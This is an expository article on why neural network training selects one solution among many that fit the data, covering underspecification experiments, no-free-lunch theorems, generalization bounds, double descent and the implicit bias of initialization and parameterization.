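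The researchers enumerated the network's circuits, the parts that connect its inputs to its output, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly when run alone. They then found 45,543 ways to read the neurons in these circuits as logic gates consistent with the neurons' activity, or about 536 per circuit. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. A match counted only if changing a step in the algorithm had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding neurons. Both algorithms had matches that met this condition, 159 in total.

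These explanations all describe a single trained network, so they don't show that training has many solutions. They do show that finding one circuit in one network and a different circuit in another is poor evidence that the networks work differently, since both descriptions might fit both networks. This problem affects the comparison of the skulls less, because that comparison is based on how the picture changes when the weights change and doesn't depend on choosing a circuit.

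### Different functions that agree on the training data

For anyone who uses a network, the most important differences are in what it does with new inputs. The clearest experiment on these is by Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, who trained networks to classify strings of parentheses as true or false. Two rules fit all their training data:

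- *Equal count* accepts a string if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones.
- *Nested* also requires that, at every point in the string, no more parentheses have closed than have opened.

The string `(())` satisfies both the equal-count rule and the nesting rule, but `)(` satisfies only the equal-count rule. Li and colleagues left strings like `)(` out of the training data, so every training string satisfied both rules or neither. They tested each network on 1,000 strings with equal counts but bad nesting. A network accepts all of these strings if it follows the equal-count rule and rejects them all if it follows the nesting rule.

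They trained 270 transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The networks had one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads per layer. (An attention head is a component that controls how much the network draws on each position in the string.) Three settings of weight decay, a procedure that shrinks the weights a little at every step, gave 18 combinations, and for each one Li and colleagues used five sets of starting weights and three data orders. Every network classified at least 99 percent of ordinary validation strings correctly. On the test strings they diverged:

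| Layers | Networks | Accepted every test string | Rejected at least 90 percent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 |

Depth made the largest visible difference, and the number of heads made no significant difference. Weight decay pushed one- and three-layer networks toward the equal count rule but two-layer networks toward the nested rule. This is evidence against the idea that weight decay favors whichever rule is simpler, since the rules were the same at every depth. Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time. All of the LSTMs rejected more than 60 percent of the test strings, so none of them had learned equal count.

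Chance also affected the result, through the starting weights and the data order. Their effects were about equally large, and in the most extreme cases changing only one of them moved the share of rejected strings by more than 90 percentage points. In *Patterning* (2026), Wang and Murfet later trained 100 new networks on the same task, using ten sets of starting weights and ten data orders. Most followed the equal-count rule and some followed the nested rule. Wang and Murfet could shift this split by changing the mix of training strings.

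Li and colleagues find clusters, but not every network clearly learned one rule or the other. About 130 of the 180 deeper networks rejected between 10 and 90 percent of the test strings. Some of these might have changed with more training, since networks that learned the nested rule often did so long after they had mastered the ordinary strings. The networks also had similar accuracy, but their losses may have differed slightly, and with longer training those differences might have affected which rule they learned.

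Eighteen networks instead judged the test strings by the first symbol alone, accepting any that began with an opening parenthesis. They can't have used this rule on ordinary strings, because it gets half of the false ones wrong. All 18 had one layer and no weight decay, and many other one-layer networks appeared to pass through the same phase during training. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is a leftover mechanism that later training suppressed only on ordinary strings. Saphra, a coauthor, had earlier compared similar vestigial features to the human tailbone.

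The experiment also found attention heads that mark where a string breaks the nesting condition, some of which may be spandrels. Among the deeper networks, 96 percent of those in which a head did this on ordinary strings rejected most of the test strings. To test whether these heads check nesting, Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly. Networks with one type of these heads got worse at rejecting badly nested strings, as expected, but networks with another type got better. Accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6 percent on average. Li and colleagues conjecture that the second type is either a side effect of learning to check nesting or a mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), an earlier study of bracket tasks, found that attention patterns varied widely between networks that differed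 only in their seed.

### Earlier cases in language, medicine and games

The same thing happens in networks trained for practical tasks. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen made 100 copies of the language model BERT and trained each one further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The training runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classifying layer and the order of the examples. On standard test questions, all 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. The researchers then tested them on sentences with the subject and object swapped, where a model has to recognize that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On these, scores ranged from 0 to 66 percent.

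*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Testing on held-out data is the usual way to catch models that have merely memorized their examples, but it can't distinguish between models that do equally well on it. In one of the paper's cases, models that diagnose eye disease from photographs of the retina differed only in their random seed. They performed about equally well on familiar cameras, but their performance varied more on a type of camera absent from training.

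In a third case, the training signal was a reward instead of a loss. CoinRun is a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, so an agent could earn the same reward by learning to get the coin or by learning to go right. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents usually ran past it to the end of the level.

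The BERT models disagreed with one another, so whatever varied between runs must be part of the explanation. The CoinRun agents, however, tended to make the same mistake across runs, which differences in seeds can't explain. To explain that mistake, we need to know what made going right the easier rule to learn.

### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

An adaptationist can reply that these examples are too easy. Many solutions work for parentheses and skulls, but far fewer work for a network that has to translate, write programs and answer questions about physics. With enough demands, perhaps only one good solution remains, and then the demands explain why training selects it.

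Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins defend a version of this idea in the second part of *Explanatory Models in Neuroscience* (2024). Their "contravariance principle" is that the harder a task is, the smaller the set of systems that can perform it. They argue that artificial networks might resemble brains because, if both face the same hard task, both have to end up in the same small set.

For a fixed architecture, adding a requirement can remove solutions but never create them. Suppose the two-weight model gets a second training example, with input (1, 1) and target 3. A still fits, but B outputs 2.5 and C outputs 5. No other pair of weights fits both examples, so A is the only solution left. If the second example instead had input (4, 2) and target 10, it would rule out none of the three. A new example narrows the choice only if the existing solutions give different outputs for it, which is why Li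 and colleagues could train on 200,000 different strings without ruling out either rule.

Experimental evidence is mixed. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks of the kind neuroscientists use to study memory and decisions. Recurrent networks process their input step by step and carry information forward in their own activity. Huang and colleagues measured how much equally successful networks differed in their behavior under new conditions, in how their activity changed over time, and in their weights. More complex tasks made the activity more alike, as the contravariance principle predicts, but they made the weights less alike and had no consistent effect on behavior. This doesn't contradict the principle's logic, because a set of solutions can shrink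 while the ones that training finds lie further apart.

Networks trained on the same task can also share part of their solution and differ in the rest. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), repeated training on one task produced networks with different internal structures, but the neurons that generated one slow rhythm remained a fairly independent group in most runs. The task may have determined that part of the solution but not the rest. In a related result, Méloux and colleagues found fewer ways to explain a network when they trained it on more logic functions at once, though the number did not fall significantly beyond four functions.

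### Do larger models converge?

Enlarging a network does not remove any of its solutions, because the larger network can reproduce the smaller one by setting the extra weights to zero. Lehman and Stanley did nearly this when they added neurons with near-zero connections to the Picbreeder networks, which still drew the same pictures. Huang and colleagues found in all three of their measures that larger networks resemble each other more than smaller ones do, but this can't be because fewer solutions were available.

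Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola made the best-known case for convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They proposed that as models grow and learn more tasks, their internal representations approach a shared statistical model of the world. To measure this, they checked whether two models agree about which inputs are most alike. More capable vision models agreed more with one another, and better language models agreed more with vision models. The highest agreement between language and vision models was about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that is high.

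Later tests support a narrower version. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated one model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent texts, into another's without using any text encoded by both models. That would be hard if the two sets of embeddings had no shared structure. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common measures of similarity rise with model size even when the similarity is due to chance. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, although the same inputs still tended to be close neighbors in different models.

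Similar representations also don't guarantee similar functions. Braun and colleagues measured how well one linear network's hidden activity predicted another's. They found that this depended mainly on the type of solution each network had, and much less on whether the two computed the same function. Two large models might therefore both represent a doctor as more similar to a lawyer than to a bicycle, and still give different answers about who visited whom.

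Even strong convergence would not by itself support the adaptationist view. Huh and colleagues suggest three causes for it: more tasks leave fewer adequate representations, larger models are better able to find the shared one, and networks have a built-in bias toward simple solutions. Only the first explains convergence by the demands of the tasks. The bias toward simplicity would select among solutions that meet those demands equally well.

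When training keeps finding the same solution, experiments can separate these possibilities by checking whether other solutions exist. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) penalized each new network for activity that resembled that of networks trained earlier. On a set of standard neuroscience tasks, this produced working solutions that ordinary training had not found. The usual networks held information in stable patterns of activity, while the new ones held it in patterns that changed over time. Some of the new networks also did better under difficult new conditions. Because the tasks have more than one good solution, they can't be the reason ordinary training keeps finding the usual one.

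## Why fitting the data was never enough to fix what is learned

Computer scientists knew long before these comparisons of trained networks that examples alone cannot determine what a program learns. *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (Mitchell, 1980) argued that a learner without a bias cannot make predictions beyond its examples. Gordon and desJardins quote Mitchell's definition of a bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", other than consistency with the examples.

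### Counting the functions that fit

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of predicting whether a bowl of oats will be tasty from whether it is hot, whether it is bright in color and whether it smells. These three yes-or-no features make 2³ = 8 kinds of bowl, and there are 2⁸ = 256 Boolean functions that label each kind "tasty" or "not tasty". Suppose someone has tried the six kinds that are not both hot and bright, and disliked them all. Each verdict rules out half of the remaining functions, so four still fit. For each untried kind, two of the four functions give "tasty" and two give "not tasty".

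More data doesn't help with the inputs that remain unseen. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 kinds of bowl. After verdicts on 1,000 of them, 2²⁴ functions (about 17 million) still fit, and for each of the other 24 kinds, half of these functions give one verdict and half give the other.

A learner's bias decides between functions that fit the data equally well. A learner that considers only functions of at most one feature, such as "tasty if hot", finds just one that fits, the function under which no bowl is tasty. Another learner, which considers only rules that require one or more features together, finds two that fit, "tasty if hot and bright" and "tasty if hot, bright and smelly". Under both rules, a hot, bright, smelly bowl is tasty. The two learners fitted the same six bowls perfectly, so their opposite predictions for that bowl must come from their biases.

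### The no-free-lunch theorems

Whatever a learner answers for the two untried bowls, it gets both right under one of the four functions, one right under two of them, and neither right under the last, so its average error is one half. Wolpert (1996) generalized this in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, with results that became known as the no-free-lunch theorems. The average error is the same for every learning algorithm and every incomplete set of examples, if we give all possible functions equal weight and count only errors on inputs outside the training set. Under these conditions, choosing the algorithm that did best on examples held back from training, as cross-validation does, is no better on average than choosing the one that did worst.

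The theorems apply when error means the share of wrong answers. With squared error, Wolpert (1995) noted, some algorithms have an advantage over others before any data arrive. But the basic point also applies to neural networks. Wolpert argued in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* that anyone who fits a training set by backpropagation, the standard way of computing a network's gradients, and relies on the result is assuming something about the physical universe.

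Critics replied that real problems do not come from a uniform distribution over all possible functions. If every labeling is equally likely, the labels a learner has seen carry no information about the rest, so the uniform distribution describes a world where learning is impossible. Wolpert agreed that some algorithms work better than others in the real world, but he wanted a formal justification for assuming any particular non-uniform distribution, and he thought an algorithm's users should provide it.

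Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the critics should never have accepted that burden. Wolpert had given no good reason for the uniform distribution, or for supposing that the universe draws learning problems from any distribution at all. A weaker result holds without that assumption. For every algorithm that takes only data as input, there is a problem on which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. They add that many standard methods take a second input, the set of functions the user wants to consider. Theorists can prove that such a method will probably find nearly the best function in a suitable set, which justifies the method but not the user's choice of set.

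The count of four functions involves no probabilities, so the question of why training selects one solution arises whoever is right about the uniform distribution. A training program with fixed architecture, settings and seed takes only data as input and returns one network. It must therefore have some bias, which cannot come from the quality of the fit.

### Choosing from a small class

Classical learning theory located the bias in the choice of a small hypothesis class, the set of functions from which the learner may choose. Suppose the class contains |H| functions, and the learner gets n independent examples from the same source as the new inputs. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

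error on new inputs ≤ error on training examples + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With 1,000 functions, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.022, so any function in the class that fits the examples perfectly is wrong on at most about 2.2 percent of new inputs. A worse function could fit all the examples only by luck, and a class of 1,000 functions is too small for this to be likely.

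This seemed to explain why learning works. It also meant that the program's choice among perfect fits hardly mattered, because two functions that are each wrong on at most 2.2 percent of inputs can disagree on at most about 4.5 percent of them.

Most useful classes are infinite, so theorists replace the number of functions with a measure of capacity such as the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, emphasize that capacity is a property of the class, not of the functions in it. A class of a few very complicated functions has low capacity, while the family of sine curves sin(αx) has infinite capacity even though it has only one adjustable number. The practical advice was to choose a class just large enough to contain a good function, because a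 class that can fit anything will also fit the noise.

### Networks that can fit anything

In *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) trained networks of increasing size on two standard image datasets. Even after the networks were large enough to fit the training images perfectly, making them larger continued to reduce their error on new images, when it should have increased it. They concluded that something other than the number of weights was limiting what the networks learned, and suggested that training might implicitly keep the overall size of the weights small.

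Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested capacity more directly. They replaced the label of every training image with a random one and trained standard networks on the result. One dataset, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 training images in 10 classes, and the other, ImageNet, has about 1.3 million in 1,000 classes. These are the accuracies, in percent, of networks trained without any explicit regularization, meaning measures such as weight decay that people add to prevent overfitting:

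| Network and data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception, CIFAR-10 | True | 100.0 | 85.75 |
| Inception, CIFAR-10 | Random | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | True | 100.0 | 76.07 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | Random | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | True | 99.53 | 59.80 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | Random | 95.20 | 0.11 |

Networks trained on random labels inevitably did no better than guessing on new images, but they fitted the training images surprisingly easily. Zhang and colleagues had not changed the learning rate or any other setting, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. The networks could even fit images made of random pixels.

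The classical bound can't explain the difference in test accuracy because it depends on the class, which was the same for true and random labels. A class that can label n examples in every possible way contains at least 2ⁿ functions, so the last term of the bound is at least √(ln 2 / 2), or about 0.59. This is higher than the 0.5 error rate expected from guessing between two labels at random. The same program with the same settings also reached the networks that had memorized random labels, which is evidence against the idea that training reaches only a small part of this large class.

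Explicit regularization doesn't account for the difference either. Weight decay and randomly cropped training images together raised Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 85.75 to 89.05 percent. On ImageNet the regularizers added 18 points, but the network already got 59.8 percent right without them, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that memorizing doesn't require an enormous network. A two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can produce any n outputs on any n distinct inputs, where each input is a list of d numbers. Their construction works as follows:

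1. Use d weights to turn each input into a single number, chosen so that no two inputs share a number. Sort the results as x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ.
2. Give each of n ReLUs a threshold, with b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ and so on. Neuron j passes on the amount by which its input exceeds bⱼ, or zero. The smallest input therefore activates only the first neuron, the next input activates the first two, and so on.
3. Set the n output weights in order. The first makes the output for x₁ correct. The second corrects the output for x₂ without disturbing x₁, because the second neuron is off there. Continue to xₙ.

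For example, let the sorted numbers be 1, 2 and 3, the target outputs 1, 0 and 1, and the thresholds 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The output weights are then 2, −6 and 10.

CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images, including the test set, each made up of 3,072 numbers. By this theorem, a network with 123,072 weights can label every training image correctly and every test image wrongly, provided no two images are identical. Fitting the training data perfectly therefore does not determine how well a network does on the test set, yet ordinary training on the true labels produced networks that did well.

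### Double descent

Making a network larger can improve it even after it fits the training data perfectly. As size increases, test error often falls, then rises to a peak near the size at which the network is barely large enough to fit the data perfectly. It then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. This pattern is called double descent. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues made it widely known in 2019, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces it back to at least 1989.

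Linear models help to explain the peak. With n examples and n weights, there is normally exactly one perfect fit, so training reaches it however badly it predicts. With more weights, there are infinitely many perfect fits, and, as Wilson writes, "the value of the loss is no longer the deciding factor" in which one training selects. The larger model can still represent the smaller model's bad solution, so its better predictions depend on training reaching a different solution.

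### Whether this needs a new explanation

Many researchers concluded that the preference for good solutions must come from training. Zhang and colleagues pointed to linear models, where SGD started from zero weights reaches the perfect fit with the smallest weights, but they warned that this is only a small part of the explanation. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Johannsen, 2026) defends a recent version of the view. In its experiments, SGD with small batches gave a test error 1.61 percentage points lower than SGD with large batches. This improvement is useful but small compared with the difference between a network that predicts well and one that guesses.

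Wilson thinks these findings never called for a new theory of generalization. A learner can safely use a huge class of functions if it has a soft inductive bias, which is a preference for some functions that doesn't rule out the others. Wilson's example is a polynomial with a great many terms, fitted with a penalty that grows for higher powers. The fit is a straight line if the data lie on one, but it uses as many terms as it needs if the data are pure noise. Much like the networks, this polynomial predicts well from orderly data and memorizes random data.

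An old bound covers such cases. Before seeing the data, assign each function h a weight P(h), so that the weights add up to at most 1. Then 1/P(h) takes the place of |H|:

error on new inputs ≤ error on training examples + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Equal weights give the classical bound again. But if functions with short descriptions get more weight, a network that compresses to a small file gets a good guarantee, however large its class. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term of the bound is about 0.12 for a network that compresses to 2,000 bits. Memorizing 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, which makes the term larger than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Wilson cites a related bound of 16.6 percent on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights.

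Wilson also argues that good generalization doesn't require the noise in SGD. Gradient descent on the full data does nearly as well, and even drawing weights at random until some fit the data can be competitive. Wilson's explanation is that solutions that generalize well take up far more of the space of weights than solutions that don't.

Sterkenburg and colleagues are not persuaded, because classical theory has a theorem that connects small classes of functions to good generalization, but they know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single function. That simplicity also depends on the language used to describe the function. The bounds that Wilson relies on are tight only if the networks that fit the data also compress well, and whether they do depends on the data. A preference for simplicity also may not suit every task. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite research which found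 that standard ReLU networks have a nearly ideal bias for classifying images but a poor one for learning from tabular data.

This objection is only partly right. If a trained network compresses to a small file, the guarantee holds for that network without further assuming that the world is simple. But the guarantee doesn't explain why training produced a network that compresses so well.

### Why a solution generalizes and why training reached it

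The debate often conflates the question of why a solution does well on new inputs with the question of why training reached it. The compression bound helps explain generalization, but it applies to a trained network no matter what program produced it. A proof that SGD ends at small weights explains how training reached a solution, but it doesn't show whether networks with small weights predict well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a survey of deep learning theory, treats selection by the training algorithm and generalization as separate questions.

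Which solution training selects is easy to confuse with how well that solution generalizes, because simplicity comes up in explanations of both. The claim that training prefers simple functions is about training, while the claim that simple functions predict well is about the data, and either can be true without the other. For example, the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin had reliably learned a rule that generalized badly.

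In the two-weight model, the run that starts at (0, 0) ends at A, whose rule is 2x1 + x2. If that is also the true rule behind the training example, A is right on every new input. If the true rule is 5x2 instead, the training example is the same, so the run still ends at A, but A is wrong on most new inputs. Training reaches A for the same reason in both cases, although A generalizes in only one.

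Performance on new inputs influences training indirectly, because researchers keep the architectures and settings that did well on test data. This may explain why they use training procedures that tend to reach good solutions, but not how those procedures reach them, since the test data aren't used to update the weights.

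## How starting weights and parameterization decide the solution

Every gradient in the two-weight model is a multiple of the input (2, 1), so training can move the weights only along that direction. From (0, 0) it can reach only points of the form (2k, k), and the only one with zero loss is A. From (0, 3) it can reach only points of the form (2k, 3 + k), so it ends at (0.8, 3.4), where the loss is also zero.

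The direction (2, 1) is perpendicular to the zero-loss line, so each run ends at the point on the line closest to its start. For a run from (0, 0), that point is the solution with the smallest norm, where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The norm is about 2.24 at A, 2.5 at B and 5 at C.

The same holds for linear models of any size. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, prove that if gradient descent with squared error converges to a perfect fit, it converges to the one closest to the starting weights. Zhao shows that starting at zero gives the same result as adding a penalty on the squared weights and letting the penalty shrink towards zero. The run from (0, 0) ends at A without any such penalty, because of its starting point and the direction of its steps.

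### The same model in different coordinates

A model's parameterization is the way its weights are mapped to the function it computes. Suppose each weight of the model is now the difference of two squares:

w1 = u1² − v1², w2 = u2² − v2²

The program trains the four numbers u1, v1, u2 and v2. Any pair (w1, w2) can still be written this way, so the model can compute exactly the same functions as before, and each function has the same loss. If all four numbers start at the same value α, then w1 and w2 both start at 0, as in the run that ended at A. (α itself can't be zero, because each number's gradient is proportional to the number, and none of them would ever move.)

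With very small steps, training ends at these solutions:

| Starting value α | Final (w1, w2) | Output on the new input (0, 1) | Final u1 divided by its starting value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | (2.00, 1.00) | 1.00 | 1.005 |
| 1 | (2.04, 0.92) | 0.92 | 1.56 |
| 0.1 | (2.42, 0.16) | 0.16 | 15.6 |
| 0.01 | (2.49, 0.02) | 0.02 | 158 |

The run ends at A when α is large and approaches B when α is small. All four runs start with the function that outputs zero everywhere and use the same training example and loss, yet they end with different functions.

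B is sparse, meaning some of its weights are zero. It also has the smallest sum of absolute weights of any solution on the line, 2.5 compared with 3 for A. C is just as sparse, but its sum is 5, because x2 is half as large as x1 and so needs twice the weight to produce the same output.

The reason for the drift towards B is that each of the four numbers changes at a rate proportional to its own size, which makes the changes exponential. If s measures how far training has progressed, then

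w1 = α²(e⁴ˢ − e⁻⁴ˢ), w2 = α²(e²ˢ − e⁻²ˢ)

When α is small, both weights have to grow a lot before the model fits the example, and w1 grows much faster than w2. By the time e²ˢ reaches 100, e⁴ˢ has reached 10,000. When α is large, s stays close to zero, where the exponentials are almost linear, so w1 grows twice as fast as w2, as in ordinary gradient descent.

### Mirror descent

*Mirror descent* is a general way to describe what the new coordinates do. An ordinary gradient step can be seen as a compromise: it reduces a straight-line estimate of the loss while paying a cost for the squared distance it travels. Mirror descent replaces the squared distance with another measure. One chooses a convex function φ and defines the distance of w from z as

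D(w, z) = φ(w) − φ(z) − ∇φ(z)·(w − z)

The update then becomes

∇φ(new w) = ∇φ(old w) − η∇L

In the two-weight model, ∇φ(w) therefore moves along the direction (2, 1), instead of w itself. When the run reaches the zero-loss line, the total change in ∇φ(w) is a multiple of (2, 1), so it is perpendicular to the line. This is the condition for the endpoint to be the solution closest to the start, as measured by D. If φ is half the sum of squared weights, the closest solution under D is also the closest in ordinary distance, which is solution A.

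For the difference of squares, each entry of ∇φ(w) is arcsinh(w/2α²), the inverse of the hyperbolic sine. As a check, the final weights of the run with α = 0.1 give 5.49 and 2.745, and the first is twice the second, as the direction (2, 1) requires. The arcsinh function is nearly linear when w is small compared with α² and grows only logarithmically when w is large. It is therefore easier to enlarge a large weight further than to move a weight near zero.

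Blake Woodworth and colleagues proved the general result in 2020, and Bartolomaeus and Rauhut restate it. It applies to linear models with any number of weights, provided that a perfect fit exists, that every u and v starts at α, and that training follows *gradient flow*, the smooth path that gradient descent approaches as its steps shrink to zero. Training then ends at the perfect fit that minimizes the sum, over all weights w, of α²q(w/α²), where

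q(z) = 2 − √(z² + 4) + z arcsinh(z/2)

For small z, q(z) is about z²/4, so a large α leads to the smallest sum of squares. For large z, q(z) grows only slightly faster than z, so a tiny α leads to nearly the smallest sum of absolute values.

### Lazy training and feature learning

The runs also differ in how much u1 grows, as the last column of the table shows. With α = 10, u1 rises by half a percent. The model then behaves almost exactly like its linear approximation at the start of training, so training selects the solution it would select for a linear model. This is the *lazy* regime, which Lénaïc Chizat, Edouard Oyallon and Francis Bach analyzed in 2019. With α = 0.01, u1 grows to 158 times its starting value, and the model comes to depend far more on one input than on the other. This is the *feature-learning*, or rich, regime. Changing the initialization scale α moves training between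 the two regimes.

Gradient flow is an idealization, because actual training takes finite steps. For the difference of squares, gradient flow keeps the product of u1 and v1 at α². A finite step multiplies u1 by 1 + g and v1 by 1 − g, where g is proportional to the learning rate, so it reduces their product to 1 − g² times its previous value. Finite steps therefore have the same effect as starting from slightly smaller weights, and this effect is largest for the weights with the largest gradients.

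Bartolomaeus and Rauhut prove a version of this for networks of any depth L, where each weight is uᴸ − vᴸ. If the steps stay below a certain limit, gradient descent converges to the solution that gradient flow would reach from altered starting weights, which differ from the original ones by an amount at most proportional to the largest step size. They prove a similar result for SGD, but only for networks without the v part. Earlier work on finite steps in such deep networks required the steps to be exponentially small. The altered start slightly penalizes the weights that have grown most, so it does not itself favor sparse solutions. In their experiments, the effect was small even at moderate learning rates.

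### A curve of solutions that compute the same function

The starting weights can also decide between solutions that compute the same function with different weights. For example, a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b can be trained to output 1 on the input 1, with loss ½(ab − 1)². The solutions form the curve ab = 1, and the network returns its input unchanged at every point on that curve.

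Under gradient flow the weights change at the rates

da/dt = −(ab − 1)b, db/dt = −(ab − 1)a

Multiplying the first rate by 2a and the second by 2b gives the same result, −2(ab − 1)ab. These are the rates at which a² and b² change, so the difference a² − b² stays constant throughout training. A run that starts at (1.5, 0) must end where ab = 1 and a² − b² = 2.25. Substituting b = 1/a gives

a⁴ − 2.25a² − 1 = 0

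and the solution is a ≈ 1.62, b ≈ 0.62. A run from (1, 1.5) would have a² − b² = −1.25 and end at a different point. Which half of the curve a run reaches, with both weights positive or both negative, depends on the sign of a + b. A run that starts with a = −b slides to (0, 0) instead and gets stuck there.

Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant because rescaling a against b doesn't change the loss, so the loss has no slope in that direction. In a ReLU network, the same argument applies to the weights into and out of each neuron. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, note that proofs of this kind of balance usually assume gradient flow. With finite steps, each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(ab − 1)². At a learning rate of 0.1, a run from (1.5, 0) ends near (1.61, 0.62), which is close to where gradient flow would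 end. Noise in the gradients can also move the weights along the curve of solutions.

The run ends 0.629 from its start at (1.5, 0), slightly farther than the nearest solution. That solution is at about (1.70, 0.59), 0.621 from the start. Training provably finds the nearest solution in linear models, but elsewhere that rule is only a rough guide.

In at least one nonlinear network, training does end exactly at the perfect solution nearest the random starting weights. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) studies networks whose neurons square a weighted sum of the inputs. A "student" network learns to imitate a fixed "teacher" network and sees every example only once. Rotating the student's neurons into one another doesn't change its output, so the perfect solutions form a continuous family. With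 six neurons in the student and three in the teacher, this family has 12 dimensions. The paper derives the result from a quantity, computed from the overlaps between student and teacher weights, that stays constant during training. Students with other starts also reached zero error, but at other points in the family. The derivation assumes a very small learning rate, labels without noise and a very large number of inputs.

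### When the start stops mattering

In all these cases some finite weights reach zero loss, but none do in classification with the usual logistic loss. Suppose each example has a label y of 1 or −1, and the model predicts the sign of w·x, the weighted sum of the inputs. The loss on each example is ln(1 + e^(−y w·x)), which is always positive. Once the model classifies every example correctly, training keeps lowering the loss by making the weights larger, without end. The predictions depend only on the direction of w, not its size.

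Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out which direction this is. They assume that the data are linearly separable, meaning that some w classifies every example correctly, and that the loss is smooth and has a tail that shrinks exponentially. The program must use gradient descent on the full data with a learning rate below a certain limit. Then, from any starting weights,

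w(t) = ŵ ln t + a remainder that grows much more slowly

where ŵ points in the direction with the maximum margin. The margin is the distance from the boundary between the two predicted classes to the closest training example. The proof depends on the exponential tail. As the weights grow, the loss on well-classified examples vanishes so quickly that only the examples nearest the boundary still contribute to the gradient.

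Suppose the example (2, 1) has the label 1 and a run starts at (0, 3). The weights still move along (2, 1), as they did in regression, but now they never stop. They pass through (2, 4) and later (200, 103), where the start has almost no influence on their direction. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) stresses that, unlike in regression, the limiting direction depends on neither the starting weights nor the step size.

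But training approaches this limit extremely slowly. After t steps the loss is of order 1/t, while the error in the direction is usually of order 1/ln t, so halving that error requires roughly squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. A real run may well stop while its starting weights still affect the solution. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow convergence could explain why continued training improves a classifier whose loss is already tiny.

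The theorem helps explain generalization as well as selection. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, combines it with older bounds showing that classifiers with a large margin tend to do well on new data. Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li extended the result in 2020 to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. For these deeper networks, the theorem guarantees only that the limit satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum of the margin. Lyu and Li also saw the margin keep growing in experiments on small image classifiers, which *Position* (2026) cites as visible evidence of the effect.

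### A conjecture that failed, and a theorem that nearly holds

The results for sparse weights suggested a similar rule for matrices. One way to fill in a matrix X from a few known entries is to write X as YYᵀ and train Y by gradient descent. If X is a 2 × 2 matrix with 1 in the top left corner and 2 in both off-diagonal positions, the last entry can be any number from 4 upwards. Choosing 4 gives a matrix of rank one, in which the second row is a multiple of the first.

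Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that gradient flow from a very small start finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which for matrices of the form YYᵀ is the sum of the diagonal entries. In the example, that solution is the matrix whose last entry is 4, which has a nuclear norm of 5. If all the matrices are diagonal, the problem reduces to the one about squared weights, and the conjecture holds. Zhao reports that it is false in general, because gradient flow sometimes finds a solution of lower rank than the one with the smallest nuclear norm. The general case is harder because a matrix's directions can rotate during training, while the weights of a vector stay on fixed axes.

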